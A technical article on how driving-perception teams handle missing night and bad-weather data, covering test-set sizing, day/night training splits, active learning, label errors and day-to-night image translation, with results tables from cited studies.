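Detectors do not always perform poorly in conditions that are rare in their data. *Detection of Human Traffic Controllers Wearing Construction Workwear via Synthetic Data Generation* reports on a detector for people who direct traffic at roadworks. Its road images included 796 taken outdoors and 196 taken in a tunnel, but performance in the two settings differed by only about 2%.

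*ShadowWolf* (2025), a system for finding wolves in wildlife-camera images, generally detected wolves better in 334 night images than in 806 daytime ones. The paper attributes this to distant wolves in the daytime images, which people recognise but the detector misses. Part of the night advantage may be spurious, because annotators probably can't see distant wolves in the dark, and a wolf they didn't label can't count as a miss.

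If a dataset has no images of a condition, m(c) is unknown, so the team should collect a test set first. If the detector does as well on that set as in daylight, the team can keep the test images as evidence and skip collecting training images. If the detector does badly, the team needs training images from other drives, because training on the test images would leave nothing to measure the improvement on.

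The test set has to be large enough to support a claim of no loss in performance. At a recall near 90%, even 196 independent people give a 95% confidence interval of about ±4 percentage points, so a difference of 2 points could easily be chance.

### How many test images are enough

For a measured recall r on n independent pedestrians, the 95% interval is approximately

r ± 1.96 × √(r × (1 − r) / n).

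| Independent night pedestrians | Interval around a recall of 80% |
|---|---|
| 100 | ±7.8 points |
| 250 | ±5.0 points |
| 1,000 | ±2.5 points |
| 2,000 | ±1.8 points |

Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many pedestrians. The approximation is inaccurate when misses are very rare. If the true miss rate is m, the chance of finding all n pedestrians is (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit for m of about 3/n, which is how we got the earlier limit of about 1% when none of 300 pedestrians were missed.

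A plan for exactly 300 pedestrians can establish the 1% bound only if the detector misses none of them. A detector with a true miss rate of 0.3%, well within the target, would miss at least one 59% of the time. Establishing the bound takes about 474 pedestrians if there is one miss, and about 630 if there are two.

Comparing an old and a new detector takes more images than roughly estimating the recall of either. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in recall from 80% to 85%, a team needs about 900 pedestrians for each version if it tests them on different images. If it tests both versions on the same images, it needs only about 470 pedestrians in total, assuming that 10% of them are found only by the new version and 5% only by the old one.

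All these numbers assume independent sightings, and frames from one drive share the same street, weather, headlights and often the same person. With k sightings per drive and a correlation ρ between their results, n sightings are worth only

n / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. Suppose a team has 2,000 sightings from 40 drives, or 50 per drive, and ρ is 0.3. They are worth about 127 independent sightings, and the interval around 80% is ±7 points instead of ±1.8. If the team doesn't know ρ, it can repeatedly draw whole drives at random from the test set and see how much the recall varies.

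Published night datasets often have this problem. *NightSteps* (2026), a test set for predicting whether a pedestrian will cross, has 244 crossings from only six clips. Even if the correlation between crossings in the same clip were only 0.1, the 244 would provide about as much information as 49 independent crossings. *YOLO-Night* trained its detector on a random 60% of a night dataset and used the rest for validation and testing. The paper acknowledges that images of the same scene may be correlated. If near-duplicates fall on both sides of such a split, the test partly measures how well the detector remembers its training images.

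### How many training images are enough

A team can estimate how many training images it needs from a learning curve, though no comparable formula gives the number. It trains the detector on a quarter, half and all of its night images and measures each version on the same night test set. Suppose 500, 1,000 and 2,000 images give miss rates of 40%, 34% and 29%. Each doubling then removes about 15% of the remaining misses. If that continued, reaching a miss rate of 15% would take just over four more doublings, or about 33,000 images in total.

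The extrapolation is optimistic if the camera limits what the detector can find, because the curve will flatten once the detector finds everyone who is visible. It is still useful before a team signs a recording contract, because a team that can afford only 5,000 images learns that that number will probably not be enough.

### The mix of day and night

The Galway study compared ways of dividing a fixed number of training images between day and night. It is dated, since its main detector, YOLOv5s, is from 2020, but it is a rare direct test of how to choose that split. Each of the five training sets had about 32,000 images from BDD100K, with roughly the same proportions of cars, pedestrians and other classes. Each test set had 5,000 images. The table shows mean average precision.

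| Night share of training images | Day test | Night test | Mixed test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.724 | 0.436 | 0.624 |
| 30% | 0.615 | 0.533 | 0.586 |
| 50% | 0.659 | 0.657 | 0.650 |
| 70% | 0.580 | 0.557 | 0.570 |
| 100% | 0.423 | 0.763 | 0.540 |

An even split of daytime and night images gave the best result on the mixed test, but it still lowered the daytime score by 0.065. Replacing 30% of the daytime images with night images raised the night score by 0.097 but lowered the daytime score by 0.109.

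The table calls for caution because the night score fell by 0.1 when the share of night images rose from 50% to 70%, although the detector had 40% more night images to learn from. The scores of three other detectors dropped at the same point, so one unlucky training run is an unlikely cause. The composition of the image sets may explain the drop.

The night-only score is also doubtful. According to the Galway study's counts, that training set used 31,890 of the 31,900 available night images. This left only ten unused images for a 5,000-image night test, so the detector probably trained on most of its test images. The study's advice to train night-only systems on night images alone depends largely on this result.

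The study also added about 2,400 to 4,300 dusk and dawn images to each set. For the detector trained on an even mix of day and night images, this raised the dusk score from 0.607 to 0.710, while the day and night scores fell slightly. The night-only detector's day score rose by 0.076, which suggests that dusk images can partly make up for missing day or night images.

Later work has tested adding night images while keeping all the daytime ones. Pavlitska, Stüven and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Specialized Object Detection via Model-Level Mixtures of Experts*, trained detectors on about 25,000 daytime images from BDD100K, the same number of night images, or both sets together. These are the results for YOLOv7.

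| Training images | Day test | Night test | Dawn and dusk test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day only | 0.601 | 0.495 | 0.580 |
| Night only | 0.492 | 0.544 | 0.510 |
| Both | 0.597 | 0.565 | 0.593 |

Across six versions of YOLOv7 and YOLOv9, adding the night images raised the night score by 0.05 to 0.11 and changed the daytime score by less than 0.005. The detectors trained on both sets also beat the night-only ones at night, by 0.02 to 0.04. They had twice as many images, and hence more training steps, so the gain doesn't come purely from variety. Still, the results contradict the advice to leave out daytime images, and they suggest that the daytime loss in the Galway study came mostly from removing such images. The ratio of day to night images matters when the labelling budget is fixed, but a team that already has labelled daytime images should generally keep them.

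Pavlitska and colleagues also combined specialist detectors for day and night, using a small network to weight their outputs for each image. With YOLOv7, the combination scored 0.548 at night, lower than the single detector trained on all the data.

When night images are very scarce, the order of training may matter. *An Optimized YOLOv5 Based Approach For Real-time Vehicle Detection At Road Intersections* (2025), which used fisheye traffic cameras, got its best night results by training on daytime images first and then on night images. This order can weaken what the network learned from the daytime images, so a team that uses it has to repeat the daytime test.

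### Targeted drives

The most direct way to fill a gap is to record the missing condition. If a crew sees two pedestrians an hour on unlit roads, 300 sightings take 150 hours, or 25 six-hour nights. Weather is harder to schedule, because fog may come on only a few mornings a year.

In *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025), Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, describes how it prepares for snow. The company first divides snow into conditions, from a light dusting to a whiteout in the air and from slush to ice on the road. It has driven tens of thousands of miles in places such as upstate New York, Michigan's Upper Peninsula and the Sierra. It uses closed courses for dangerous situations, such as losing grip on ice, and simulation for events too rare to wait for, such as heavy snow in New Orleans.

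Those snowy miles amount to less than a thousandth of the more than 100 million driverless miles that Waymo cites for its whole fleet, so collecting them through ordinary operation would be slow. The account is a company blog post that describes how a large operator organises the work, but it gives no image counts or detection rates, so it doesn't show how well the result performs in snow.

A drive planned to fill one gap can leave a related one unfilled. All three night scenes in *DRIVE-C* (2026), a dataset for testing driving systems on degraded video, are urban and cloudy, and its documentation warns that results on them do not apply to night driving in general. *DarkDriving* (2026) contains 9,538 pairs of real images that show the same view by day and by night. They were recorded on a closed test field with little traffic, so only cars are labelled, and the labels would be no use for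 a pedestrian detector.

A better plan is to vary the other attributes deliberately. The City-Night3K dataset, described in *A Frequency Domain-Enhanced Transformer for Nighttime Object Detection*, balances its images across lighting (street lights, headlights alone, light from behind), weather (clear, rain, fog) and amount of traffic. A team can use pairwise coverage to keep the number of drives manageable.

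### Searching recordings that already exist

The missing images may already be on a company's disks. A single vehicle can record terabytes an hour (*SMc2f*, 2026), too much for anyone to watch in full. The easiest first step is to filter the recordings by position, past weather and computed sun height. A vision-language model can then search what remains.

*WOD-E2E* (2025) describes how Waymo used fixed rules and multimodal language models to select unusual scenes from millions of miles of recordings. The search used 11 categories, including roadworks, cyclists and objects on the road. None is a lighting or weather condition, so a similar search could return thousands of difficult scenes without filling a gap in night data.

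The selection rule in *nuReasoning* (2026) has a different weakness. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a large model from Google, scores 30-second clips from 1 to 10, sampling them at one frame per second. A clip counts as valuable only if something unusual clearly changes how the recording car drives. This removes curiosities that don't matter for driving, but it would also discard clips that a detection team needs, such as one where the car didn't brake because a pedestrian in the dark went unnoticed.

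Comparing such searches requires a dataset in which someone has found all the rare items by hand. *SearchAD* (2026) provides one, with more than 423,000 images from 11 driving datasets, annotated for 90 rare categories. Annotating them took eight months.

### Letting the detector choose

Even after filtering, labelling every remaining image takes too much work. *Active Learning for Deep Detection Neural Networks* (2019) reports that marking the pedestrians in one urban scene takes 35 seconds or more. At that rate, two million images would take over 19,000 hours. Active learning reduces this work by using the current detector to choose which images people should label.

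A common method trains several networks separately and looks for images on which they disagree. For one position in an image, let p be a network's probability that a pedestrian is there. Its uncertainty is the entropy

H(p) = −p × log₂ p − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p),

which is 0 when the network is certain and 1 when p is 0.5. The disagreement score, called mutual information, is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions.

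If eight networks all give 0.5, the score is 1 − 1 = 0. If four give 0.95 and four give 0.05, the average is still 0.5, but each network is fairly certain, and the score is 1 − 0.29 = 0.71. The first pattern may come from a blur that nobody could identify, while the second suggests that more labelled examples would resolve the disagreement. The score is also close to zero when all eight networks confidently overlook a pedestrian, so the method can miss the most dangerous failures.

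*Scalable Active Learning for Object Detection* (Haussmann, Fenzi and colleagues, 2020) describes an early large-scale trial of this at Nvidia. The team had trained its detector on 850,000 images, few of which showed pedestrians or cyclists at night. Eight networks scored two million unlabelled night images, and the team labelled the 19,000 with the highest scores. Experts chose another 19,000 by hand. The table shows the gain in mean average precision, in percentage points, after adding each selection to the training set.

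| Who chose the new images | Bicycles, all new test images | People, all new test images | Bicycles, experts' test images | People, experts' test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 1.36 | 0.74 | 2.28 | 1.28 |
| The networks | 5.94 | 3.28 | 3.18 | 1.35 |

Labelling took almost the same time for both selections. The first two columns favour the networks' selection, because some of the test images came from it too. On the experts' test images, the advantage for people nearly disappears. Neither test set was a random sample of night driving, so the figures don't show how much either selection would help on the road.

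The experts tended to choose long runs of frames from one video, which may explain much of their disadvantage. Ranking by score alone has a similar weakness, because neighbouring frames get similar scores. In a smaller experiment, Haussmann and colleagues also used the distance between embeddings, which improved the result by up to about one point over ranking by score alone.

Some scores favour crowded images. In one comparison, the most accurate score selected images with almost twice as many labelled boxes as random selection did, so part of its advantage came from more labelling. *Learnability-Driven Submodular Optimization for Active Roadside 3D Detection* (2026), on roadside cameras, therefore limits the total number of labelled objects as well as the number of images.

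The Nvidia team also had to know that night was the problem before it assembled the two million images, so active learning selected useful images for a gap that people had already identified.

### Triggers in a deployed fleet

Cars in use encounter rare conditions far more often than a recording crew does, but they can't upload everything. Developers therefore install triggers that save a short clip when, for example, the driver brakes hard and the detector has found nothing, radar and camera detections don't match, or a pedestrian detection disappears for a few frames. Triggers can also respond to a condition, such as windscreen wipers running while the sun is far below the horizon.

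False triggers add up quickly. If 100,000 cars each drive for an hour a day and a trigger fires wrongly once per hour of driving, the fleet uploads 100,000 useless clips a day. Night is especially difficult for triggers that detect faulty images. The baseline monitor in *DRIVE-C* gave two undamaged night clips lower health scores than many deliberately damaged clips because it misclassified natural darkness as a lens fault.

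A trigger based on disagreement finds a miss only if the driver or another sensor noticed the object. The clips it collects contain far more failures than ordinary driving does, so the team should also collect a small random sample of night clips for testing.

### Wrong labels in dark images

New night images are useful only with correct labels. Yang, Zhen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Enhancing nighttime vehicle detection with day-to-night style transfer and labeling-free augmentation* that even people struggle to label objects accurately in low light. A large detector can produce labels automatically, but it is likely to miss the same faint pedestrians that people miss. During training, an unlabelled pedestrian counts as background, so the loss penalises the new detector for finding them.

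*Building Blocks for Robust and Effective Semi-Supervised Real-World Object Detection* (2025) found that human annotators and labelling tools often overlook distant or partly hidden objects. Adding one artificial error per image lowered mean average precision by up to 6%.

Missing labels also inflate the test result. Suppose 100 pedestrians are present at night, the annotators mark the 80 clearest, and the detector finds 72 of those and none of the others. Its measured recall is 90%, but its true recall is 72%.

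Automatic labels can widen the gap between day and night. In the fisheye-camera study, all the automatically labelled images showed daytime, and adding them did not improve detection at night.

Video makes dark frames somewhat easier to label, because an annotator who sees a pedestrian clearly under a street lamp can follow the same person back into the dark. A recording car can also carry lidar or a thermal camera just for labelling, even if the production car won't have one. For test sets, two people should label each image independently. *NightSteps*, which had a single annotator, recommends this for its own dataset too.

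### When light is the limit

Pavlitska and colleagues used equal numbers of day and night images, but every version of their combined detectors still scored lower at night. Differences between the scenes may explain some of the lower scores, but darkness itself probably contributes.

The simplest response to a gap is to restrict the operating domain. Low beams reach about 50 metres, according to the Galway study. With a reaction time of one second and braking at 7 metres per second squared, a car can stop within that distance from at most about 73 km/h. On a wet road that allows only 4 metres per second squared, the limit is 59 km/h. A pedestrian in black may become visible at only 10 metres, and to stop in that distance, even on a dry road, the car would have to be travelling below about 24 km/h. A night speed limit can therefore protect such a pedestrian better than thousands of new images,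 but few customers would accept a limit of 24 km/h.

The other option is a sensor that doesn't depend on visible light.

| Sensor | Advantage at night | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Thermal camera | Detects heat without any lamp | Low resolution; objects at the temperature of their surroundings can disappear |
| Near-infrared camera with its own lamp | Image resembles an ordinary one, and the lamp dazzles nobody | Other light sources can dazzle the camera |
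| Lidar | Works about as well as by day | Expensive; heavy rain and fog interfere with its beams |
| Radar | Largely unaffected by light and weather | Poor at telling what an object is |

Each new sensor needs its own training data and its own list of conditions to cover. For a thermal camera, a lack of images from warm summer evenings could be a more serious gap than a lack of images from dark winter nights. Waymo combines cameras, radar and lidar, and heats and cleans the sensors, but it still sets rules for the local conditions in which its cars may operate.

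### Giving existing night images more weight

A team that cannot record more night images can make better use of the ones it has. If night images make up 5% of the training set and day images the rest, giving the two groups equal total weight makes each night image count 95/5 = 19 times as much as a day image. Oversampling has much the same effect by showing each night image 19 times as often.

Neither method adds new scenes. If 500 night images come from ten drives, the detector trains on the same ten drives repeatedly and may memorise them. Training also becomes noisier. With 9,500 day images of weight 1 and 500 night images of weight 19, the weighted average is only about as stable as one over 1,900 equally weighted images. It is reasonable to start with a smaller factor, such as 5, and increase it only if results improve on night drives kept out of training.

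Repeating images can still help when they are well chosen. Haussmann and colleagues let their networks select images already in the training set as well as new ones. The detector reached 73.2% with 402,000 different images, some of them repeated, compared with 69.5% with 700,000 different images and no repeats. Repeating difficult images helped more than adding easier ones, but the dataset was large enough to make memorising less likely.

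Weighting images to balance one attribute can leave another unbalanced. For the wildlife cameras, Hashemi and colleagues weighted images so that those with and without animals counted equally overall. Their combined training set had 2,668 daytime images with animals and 508 without, but 3,541 night images with animals and only 161 without. After weighting, images with animals make up about 36% of the total daytime weight and 70% of the total night weight, so a network could learn to treat darkness as a sign of an animal. Weighting each combination of class and condition separately would prevent this, but it would give the 161 empty night images a very large influence.

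### Darkening daytime images

Software can also make daytime images darker during training and keep their labels. The simplest method multiplies every pixel by a constant. Gamma correction changes a pixel value x between 0 and 255 to

255 × (x / 255)^γ.

With γ = 2.5, a mid-grey of 128 becomes 46, while a bright 230 becomes 197. The image gets darker and its contrast increases.

Darkening alone leaves the image with unrealistically little noise. Dividing a pixel's value by 100 doesn't change its signal-to-noise ratio, but collecting 100 times fewer photons would lower the ratio by a factor of 10. A better simulation converts the stored values back to amounts of light, reduces them, and draws each pixel's value at random from the distribution expected for so few photons.

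Even then, the picture is a badly exposed daytime image. The shadows still come from the sun, the street lamps are off, and no headlights light the road. Training on these copies can make a detector less sensitive to brightness and noise, but they contain no examples of glare or of a person lit only from the knees down.

Results from brightening night images also suggest that brightness is only part of the problem. The Galway study describes earlier work in which equalising the contrast of night images changed accuracy by about 1%. Other enhancement methods produced pleasing pictures but did not improve detection.

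Altered copies can also be used to set the confidence threshold above which a detector reports an object. In *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling*, Becker, Weiss and Hübner (2026) applied 17 kinds of degradation, including noise, blur and changes in contrast, to labelled images of people. The best threshold was about 0.27 for clean images but only 0.05 for heavily pixelated ones. A small network that estimated the right threshold for each image raised the average F1 score from 0.641 to 0.660 without retraining the detector. The gain is modest, and the test used artificially degraded images instead of real night images. With a lower threshold, the detector also finds more people but raises more false alarms, and it still misses anyone to whom it gives no score.

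Brightness, gamma and noise adjustments apply the same rule to every pixel, whatever it shows. Software has to recognise street lamps and sky to light the lamps and darken the sky behind them, so developers have turned to generative day-to-night translation.

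## Turning daytime images into night images

In day-to-night translation, a network converts a labelled daytime image of a street into an image of the same street at night, and the developer reuses the boxes drawn on the original. If this works, a team with 30,000 labelled daytime images gets 30,000 labelled night images without sending out a crew to collect them. The labels may be better than those on real night images, because the annotators drew them on daytime images, where objects are easier to see.

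### Two requirements that can conflict

Labels inherited from the daytime image are useful only if the translated image resembles real night and every labelled object is still inside its box. The unaltered daytime image meets only the second requirement, and a real night photograph of a different street meets only the first, because its objects wouldn't be where the boxes are.

In *One-Step Image Translation with Text-to-Image Models*, Parmar, Park and colleagues (2024) therefore measure the two separately. They use FID to measure resemblance to real night images, and a structure distance to compare the layouts of the original and translated images in a network's embedding. Lower is better for both. The table shows three translators described below and InstructPix2Pix, which edits images according to written instructions.

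| Method | Day to night, FID | Day to night, structure distance | Clear to foggy, FID | Clear to foggy, structure distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CycleGAN | 36.3 | 3.6 | 153.3 | 3.6 |
| CUT | 40.7 | 3.5 | 152.6 | 3.4 |
| InstructPix2Pix | 80.7 | 2.1 | 170.8 | 7.6 |
| CycleGAN-Turbo | 31.3 | 3.0 | 137.0 | 1.4 |

InstructPix2Pix preserved the layout best in the night task, but its images looked least like the real night images. In the fog task it was worst on both measures, yet human judges preferred its images to those of CycleGAN-Turbo in 69% of comparisons. Neither measure is sensitive to small objects, so a translator's score may hardly change if it erases a distant pedestrian.

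The two requirements sometimes conflict. A pedestrian in black who is obvious at noon may be invisible on the same road at night. Keeping the person visible in the translated image makes detection unrealistically easy. But if the translator darkens the scene faithfully, the bounding box marks a person who can't be seen in the image, and training penalises the detector for missing them.

### Cycle consistency

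Pairs of images that show the same view by day and by night would be the simplest data for training a day-to-night translation model, but such pairs are rare. *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks* (Zhu, Park and colleagues, 2017) introduced CycleGAN, a method that needs only a set of day images and a set of night images. The images don't need labels, and the two sets don't need to show the same views.

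A generator G turns day images into night images, while a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell G's outputs from real night photographs. G's adversarial loss is lower when the discriminator mistakes its outputs for real photographs. This pushes the outputs towards the look of night, but the loss only compares them with night photographs as a set, so a sufficiently flexible G could turn each daytime image into a convincing night view of some other street and still have a low loss.

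CycleGAN therefore trains a second generator F, which turns night into day, and adds a loss for the round trip:

L_cycle = mean of |F(G(x)) − x| over day images + mean of |G(F(y)) − y| over night images,

where the bars stand for the sum of the absolute pixel differences. Day turned into night and back should give the original image.

This loss only compares the original image with its reconstruction after the round trip. If G moved every pedestrian 30 pixels to the left and F moved them back, the cycle loss would be zero and the night street would look plausible, but all the boxes would be wrong. Such a uniform shift is unlikely in practice, but the loss also doesn't penalize smaller distortions that F can undo.

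The loss also requires too much. Shopfronts and tree trunks that are visible in a daytime image should disappear in the dark, but F has to restore them from the night image. G must therefore either leave them too visible or hide the information in a faint pattern that F can decode. In *Contrastive Learning for Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation*, Park, Efros and colleagues (2020) similarly argue that cycle consistency assumes a one-to-one relation between the two kinds of image, which is often too strict, especially when one kind contains more information than the other.

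### Matching corresponding patches

Their alternative, CUT, takes the same two sets of images but drops the second generator. It compares each patch of the translated image with the patch at the same position in the original and with N other patches from the original. If v, v⁺ and v⁻ are the embeddings of the translated patch, its counterpart and one of the others, the loss is

−log [ e^(v·v⁺/τ) / (e^(v·v⁺/τ) + Σ e^(v·v⁻/τ)) ],

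where the sum runs over the N other patches and τ is 0.07. The fraction is the probability of picking the right counterpart. With 127 other patches, a similarity of 0.9 to the counterpart and 0.5 to each of the others gives a probability of 70% and a loss of 0.35. If the translated patch resembled all 128 equally, the probability would be below 1% and the loss 4.85.

If the translation moved a pedestrian by 30 pixels, the loss would now rise, because the translated patch would match the wrong part of the original. To test the correspondence, Park and colleagues generated street images from the Cityscapes label maps and ran a segmentation network on them. The network assigned 68.8% of pixels to the right class in images generated by CUT and 55.9% in those generated by CycleGAN.

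However, the embeddings come from the generator's own encoder, which learns during training to ignore differences between the two kinds of image. If it learns to ignore a red glow on a dark wall, the generator can add one without penalty. In the published failure cases, CUT painted zebra stripes on the background behind a horse in an unfamiliar pose, and added a tongue when turning a cat into a dog.

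One systematic cause of translation errors is a difference in content between the two sets of images. According to *Semantically Robust Unpaired Image Translation for Data with Unmatched Semantics Statistics* (2020), CUT can turn one kind of object into another when the sets differ in this way. Night street images, for example, have more lit lamps and often fewer pedestrians than daytime ones. The adversarial loss rewards a generator for reproducing these differences, which it can do by adding lights or removing people.

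### One-step diffusion models

CycleGAN and CUT learn what night looks like only from the images in their training set. A diffusion model has already learned from a huge collection of captioned images to turn random noise into a picture that fits a description. It usually does this in dozens of small steps, though newer versions such as SD-Turbo need only one.

Parmar and colleagues turned SD-Turbo into a translator called CycleGAN-Turbo. They feed it the daytime image in place of the noise, together with a caption such as "driving in the night". Most of the original parameters stay fixed, and training adjusts a small set of extra weights, a technique called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). For a fixed matrix W₀, the adapted matrix is

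W = W₀ + AB,

where A has only r columns and B only r rows. If W₀ has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns and r is 8, training adjusts 16,000 numbers instead of a million.

The underlying model compresses each image by a factor of 8 in both directions, so a pedestrian 20 pixels wide and 50 high shrinks to about 2.5 by 6 cells and loses much of their shape. CycleGAN-Turbo therefore adds connections that carry fine detail around the compression. Without them, its structure distance for night rose from 3.0 to 4.0. Starting from random parameters instead of pretrained ones raised FID from 31.3 to 86.3. With the pretrained parameters, 100 night images were enough for an FID of 31.8.

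The generator is trained with the cycle loss, an adversarial loss, and an identity loss that penalizes changes to images that already show night. None of these losses uses object labels, so they penalize erasing a pedestrian no more than erasing an equally large patch of wall.

### Lights that were not in the scene

*Bridging Day and Night* (Li, Tan and Tan, 2026) tested how much such errors affect a detector. For each of 11 translators, the study trained Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, on 36,728 real daytime images from BDD100K plus translated night images, and tested it on 3,929 real night images. The scores below are mean average precision for all classes and average precision for the two individual classes. They are low partly because the test also uses stricter thresholds than the usual half for the overlap between predicted and true boxes.

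| Training images | All classes | Pedestrians | Traffic lights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real day only | 0.138 | 0.130 | 0.083 |
| Real day and InstructPix2Pix | 0.108 | 0.119 | 0.035 |
| Real day and CycleGAN | 0.132 | 0.125 | 0.046 |
| Real day and CUT | 0.141 | 0.141 | 0.054 |
| Real day and the new method | 0.174 | 0.154 | 0.086 |
| Real night only | 0.179 | 0.144 | 0.119 |

All ten earlier translators made the detector worse at finding traffic lights. Their generators had added red and green spots, headlights and tail lights to the background, because a discriminator that associates such lights with night is more likely to classify the images as real. The invented traffic lights have no bounding boxes, so the detector learns to treat them as background.

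The new method adds two losses to prevent this. A segmentation network learns from real night images which pixels belong to each labelled class. The first loss is the average of Σ p² over all pixels outside the labelled objects in a translated image, where p is the probability the network gives each class. The second pushes the embeddings of suspicious pixels away from the average embedding of real cars, traffic lights and so on. Without these losses, the overall score was 0.141. The score for traffic lights exceeded that of training on daytime images only when both losses were used, and then by just 3%. The 31.7% gain that the paper reports for traffic lights is relative to the best earlier translator.

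The detector in the last row, presented in the paper as the upper limit, is not quite that, because it was trained on real night images without any daytime images. In the BDD100K experiments of Pavlitska and colleagues, training on both worked better than training on night images alone. A practical drawback of the method is that it needs boxes on real night images to train the segmentation network, and a team that has such boxes could train its detector on them directly.

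### How Contrastive-SDXL keeps pedestrians in place

George, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Illumination-Induced Domain Shift in Night-Time Pedestrian Detection for Intelligent Vehicles*, take a different approach and put a pedestrian detector into the training of the generator. Their translator, Contrastive-SDXL, adapts the one-step diffusion model SDXL-Turbo with LoRA weights. It minimises

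L = L_sem + 0.5 × L_det + 0.1 × L_idt + 0.01 × L_adv.

The semantic loss L_sem compares patches of the day and night images and has two parts. The first measures how similar each patch is to the other patches of its own image, and penalises differences between these similarities in the two images. The second matches corresponding patches much as CUT does, but gives more weight to unrelated patches that are easily confused with the right one. An unrelated patch with a similarity of 0.9 to the right one counts about 1.5 times as much as one with a similarity of 0.1.

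The embeddings come from DINOv2, a general-purpose vision network. Its parameters stay fixed, but small layers on top of it are trained. Versions that used the generator's own features instead produced artefacts and lost pedestrians. This comparison is based on example images, without detection scores.

To compute L_det, a YOLO11 detector runs on the translated image, and its ordinary training loss compares the detections with the inherited boxes. The detector is frozen, so the loss adjusts the generator instead. The loss rises if a pedestrian fades, changes shape or drifts out of the box, or if the detector detects a pedestrian where no label exists. A possible side effect is that the generator makes pedestrians easier to see than they would be at night, since this also lowers the loss.

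The adversarial loss L_adv, which uses CLIP embeddings, counters this by rewarding realistic-looking images. The identity loss L_idt is the pixel difference between a real night image and the generator's output for it. Both losses require real night images, but not labels. George and colleagues don't state how many night images they used to train the generator, but their experiments use the EuroCity Persons dataset, whose night training set has 4,000. "Synthetic only" in their results therefore describes the detector's training data, not the generator's.

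### Results on EuroCity Persons

George and colleagues started with two detectors, Pedestron and YOLO26, already trained on the dataset's daytime images. They translated another 4,266 labelled daytime images, fine-tuned the detectors on the translated images, and tested them on real night images. The table shows the log-average miss rate for all pedestrians.

| Images used for fine-tuning | Pedestron | YOLO26 |
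|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 19% |
| InstructPix2Pix | 37% | 29% |
| CycleGAN-Turbo | 21% | 21% |
| Contrastive-SDXL | 16% | 18% |
| Contrastive-SDXL and some real night images | 14% | 17% |
| All 4,000 real night images | 14% | 16% |

The real images added in the fifth row number about 850 for Pedestron and 210 for YOLO26. The original detectors missed 14% and 15% of pedestrians by day, so their miss rates were six and four percentage points higher at night. The translated images alone reduced the night miss rate by four points for Pedestron but only one for YOLO26. With 850 real images added, Pedestron matched full real-night training overall and on small pedestrians, but it still missed 23% of occluded pedestrians, compared with 22% after full real-night training.

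Nobody fine-tuned the detectors on the 850 or 210 real images alone, so we don't know how much the translated images contributed to the result of mixing them with real ones. Their contribution may be modest, since adding 850 real images to the poor InstructPix2Pix set cut Pedestron's miss rate from 37% to 19%. Nobody fine-tuned on the 4,266 daytime images without translating them, either. These images were new to the detectors, so some of the gain could come from extra streets and people rather than from darkness.

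The comparison with other translators favours Contrastive-SDXL because it was trained on EuroCity Persons, while the other two were used as published. InstructPix2Pix also shrank the images from 1,920 to 576 pixels wide, which reduces a pedestrian 50 pixels high to about 16. That alone would make its images poor training data for detecting small pedestrians.

Contrastive-SDXL had the lowest FID, at 22.57, followed by CycleGAN-Turbo at 38.36 and InstructPix2Pix at 64.11. The three translators ranked in the same order by miss rate. A second distance, calculated from a detector's embeddings, was also lowest for Contrastive-SDXL, at 11.3, but it was higher for CycleGAN-Turbo (37.4) than for InstructPix2Pix (31.8), even though the InstructPix2Pix images were by far the most harmful. Untranslated daytime images scored 34.8, so by this measure CycleGAN-Turbo moved them slightly further from real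 night.

The paper also removes single loss terms.

| Version | FID | Pedestron | YOLO26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 22.57 | 16.0% | 18.0% |
| Without the detector loss | 24.9 | 16.0% | 19.8% |
| Without the identity loss | 27.4 | 17.0% | 21.9% |

The detector loss did not change Pedestron's overall miss rate, but it lowered the rate for occluded pedestrians from 26% to 25%. It helped YOLO26 more, perhaps because the loss uses a detector from the same family. Removing the identity loss worsened results more than removing the detector loss, and without either one YOLO26 did worse than with no night images. Small differences are weak evidence, because the paper gives a single result for each version and rounds most of them to whole percentages.

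### Rain, fog and snow by written instruction

A team with no images of a condition can't train any of these translators for it, but it can try an image editor. *Object detection in adverse weather conditions for autonomous vehicles using Instruct Pix2Pix* (Gurbindo, Brando and colleagues, 2025) applied one to clear daytime images from BDD100K. For night, the researchers first used the prompt "What would it look like at night?" and then "Add a lot of darkness." They used separate instructions for rain, fog and snow, and kept the edits weak to limit invented detail.

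They then looked through the results and removed images with missing objects or extreme changes. Of 4,247 edited images per condition, they kept 97% for night, 89% for snow, 81% for rain and 70% for fog.

Fog may be harder because its effect depends on distance. In uniform fog, an object at distance d keeps a fraction e^(−βd) of its contrast, where β describes how thick the fog is. With β = 0.03 per metre, a car at 20 metres keeps 55% of its contrast and one at 80 metres keeps 9%. The editor receives no distances, so it can easily hide a near object or leave a far one too clear.

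The detectors were trained either on clear images only or on a set in which edited images replaced half of the clear ones. The test used 250 real images for each condition. The clear-weather images came from BDD100K, and the rest came from ACDC, a dataset recorded in bad weather and at night. These are the mean average precision scores.

| Test condition | Faster R-CNN, clear images only | Faster R-CNN, half edited | YOLOv10 Medium, clear images only | YOLOv10 Medium, half edited |
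|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 0.635 | 0.728 | 0.375 | 0.372 |
| Night | 0.345 | 0.413 | 0.182 | 0.169 |
| Rain | 0.348 | 0.375 | 0.192 | 0.182 |
| Fog | 0.429 | 0.449 | 0.255 | 0.256 |
| Snow | 0.413 | 0.435 | 0.224 | 0.215 |

Faster R-CNN improved in every condition, but it improved most on clear days, even though it trained on half as many clear-day images as before. Learning what night or rain looks like can't explain that larger gain. The edited images may have added general variety, which kept the detector from memorising its small training set, or the first training run may have gone badly. YOLOv10 gained nothing, and its average precision for pedestrians at night fell from 0.222 to 0.173.

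In the CARLA driving simulator, the same procedure helped every detector, and Faster R-CNN's night score rose from 0.556 to 0.717. A developer who tested only in simulation would have expected far more than the method delivered on real images.

InstructPix2Pix helped one detector here, but it did harm in the experiments of Li and colleagues and of George and colleagues. The choice of detector can't fully explain the difference, since Li and colleagues also used Faster R-CNN. The milder edits probably helped. Starting with a weaker detector, trained on about 5,000 images instead of nearly 37,000, may have helped too. Checking the images by hand mattered less for night, where it removed only 3% of them.

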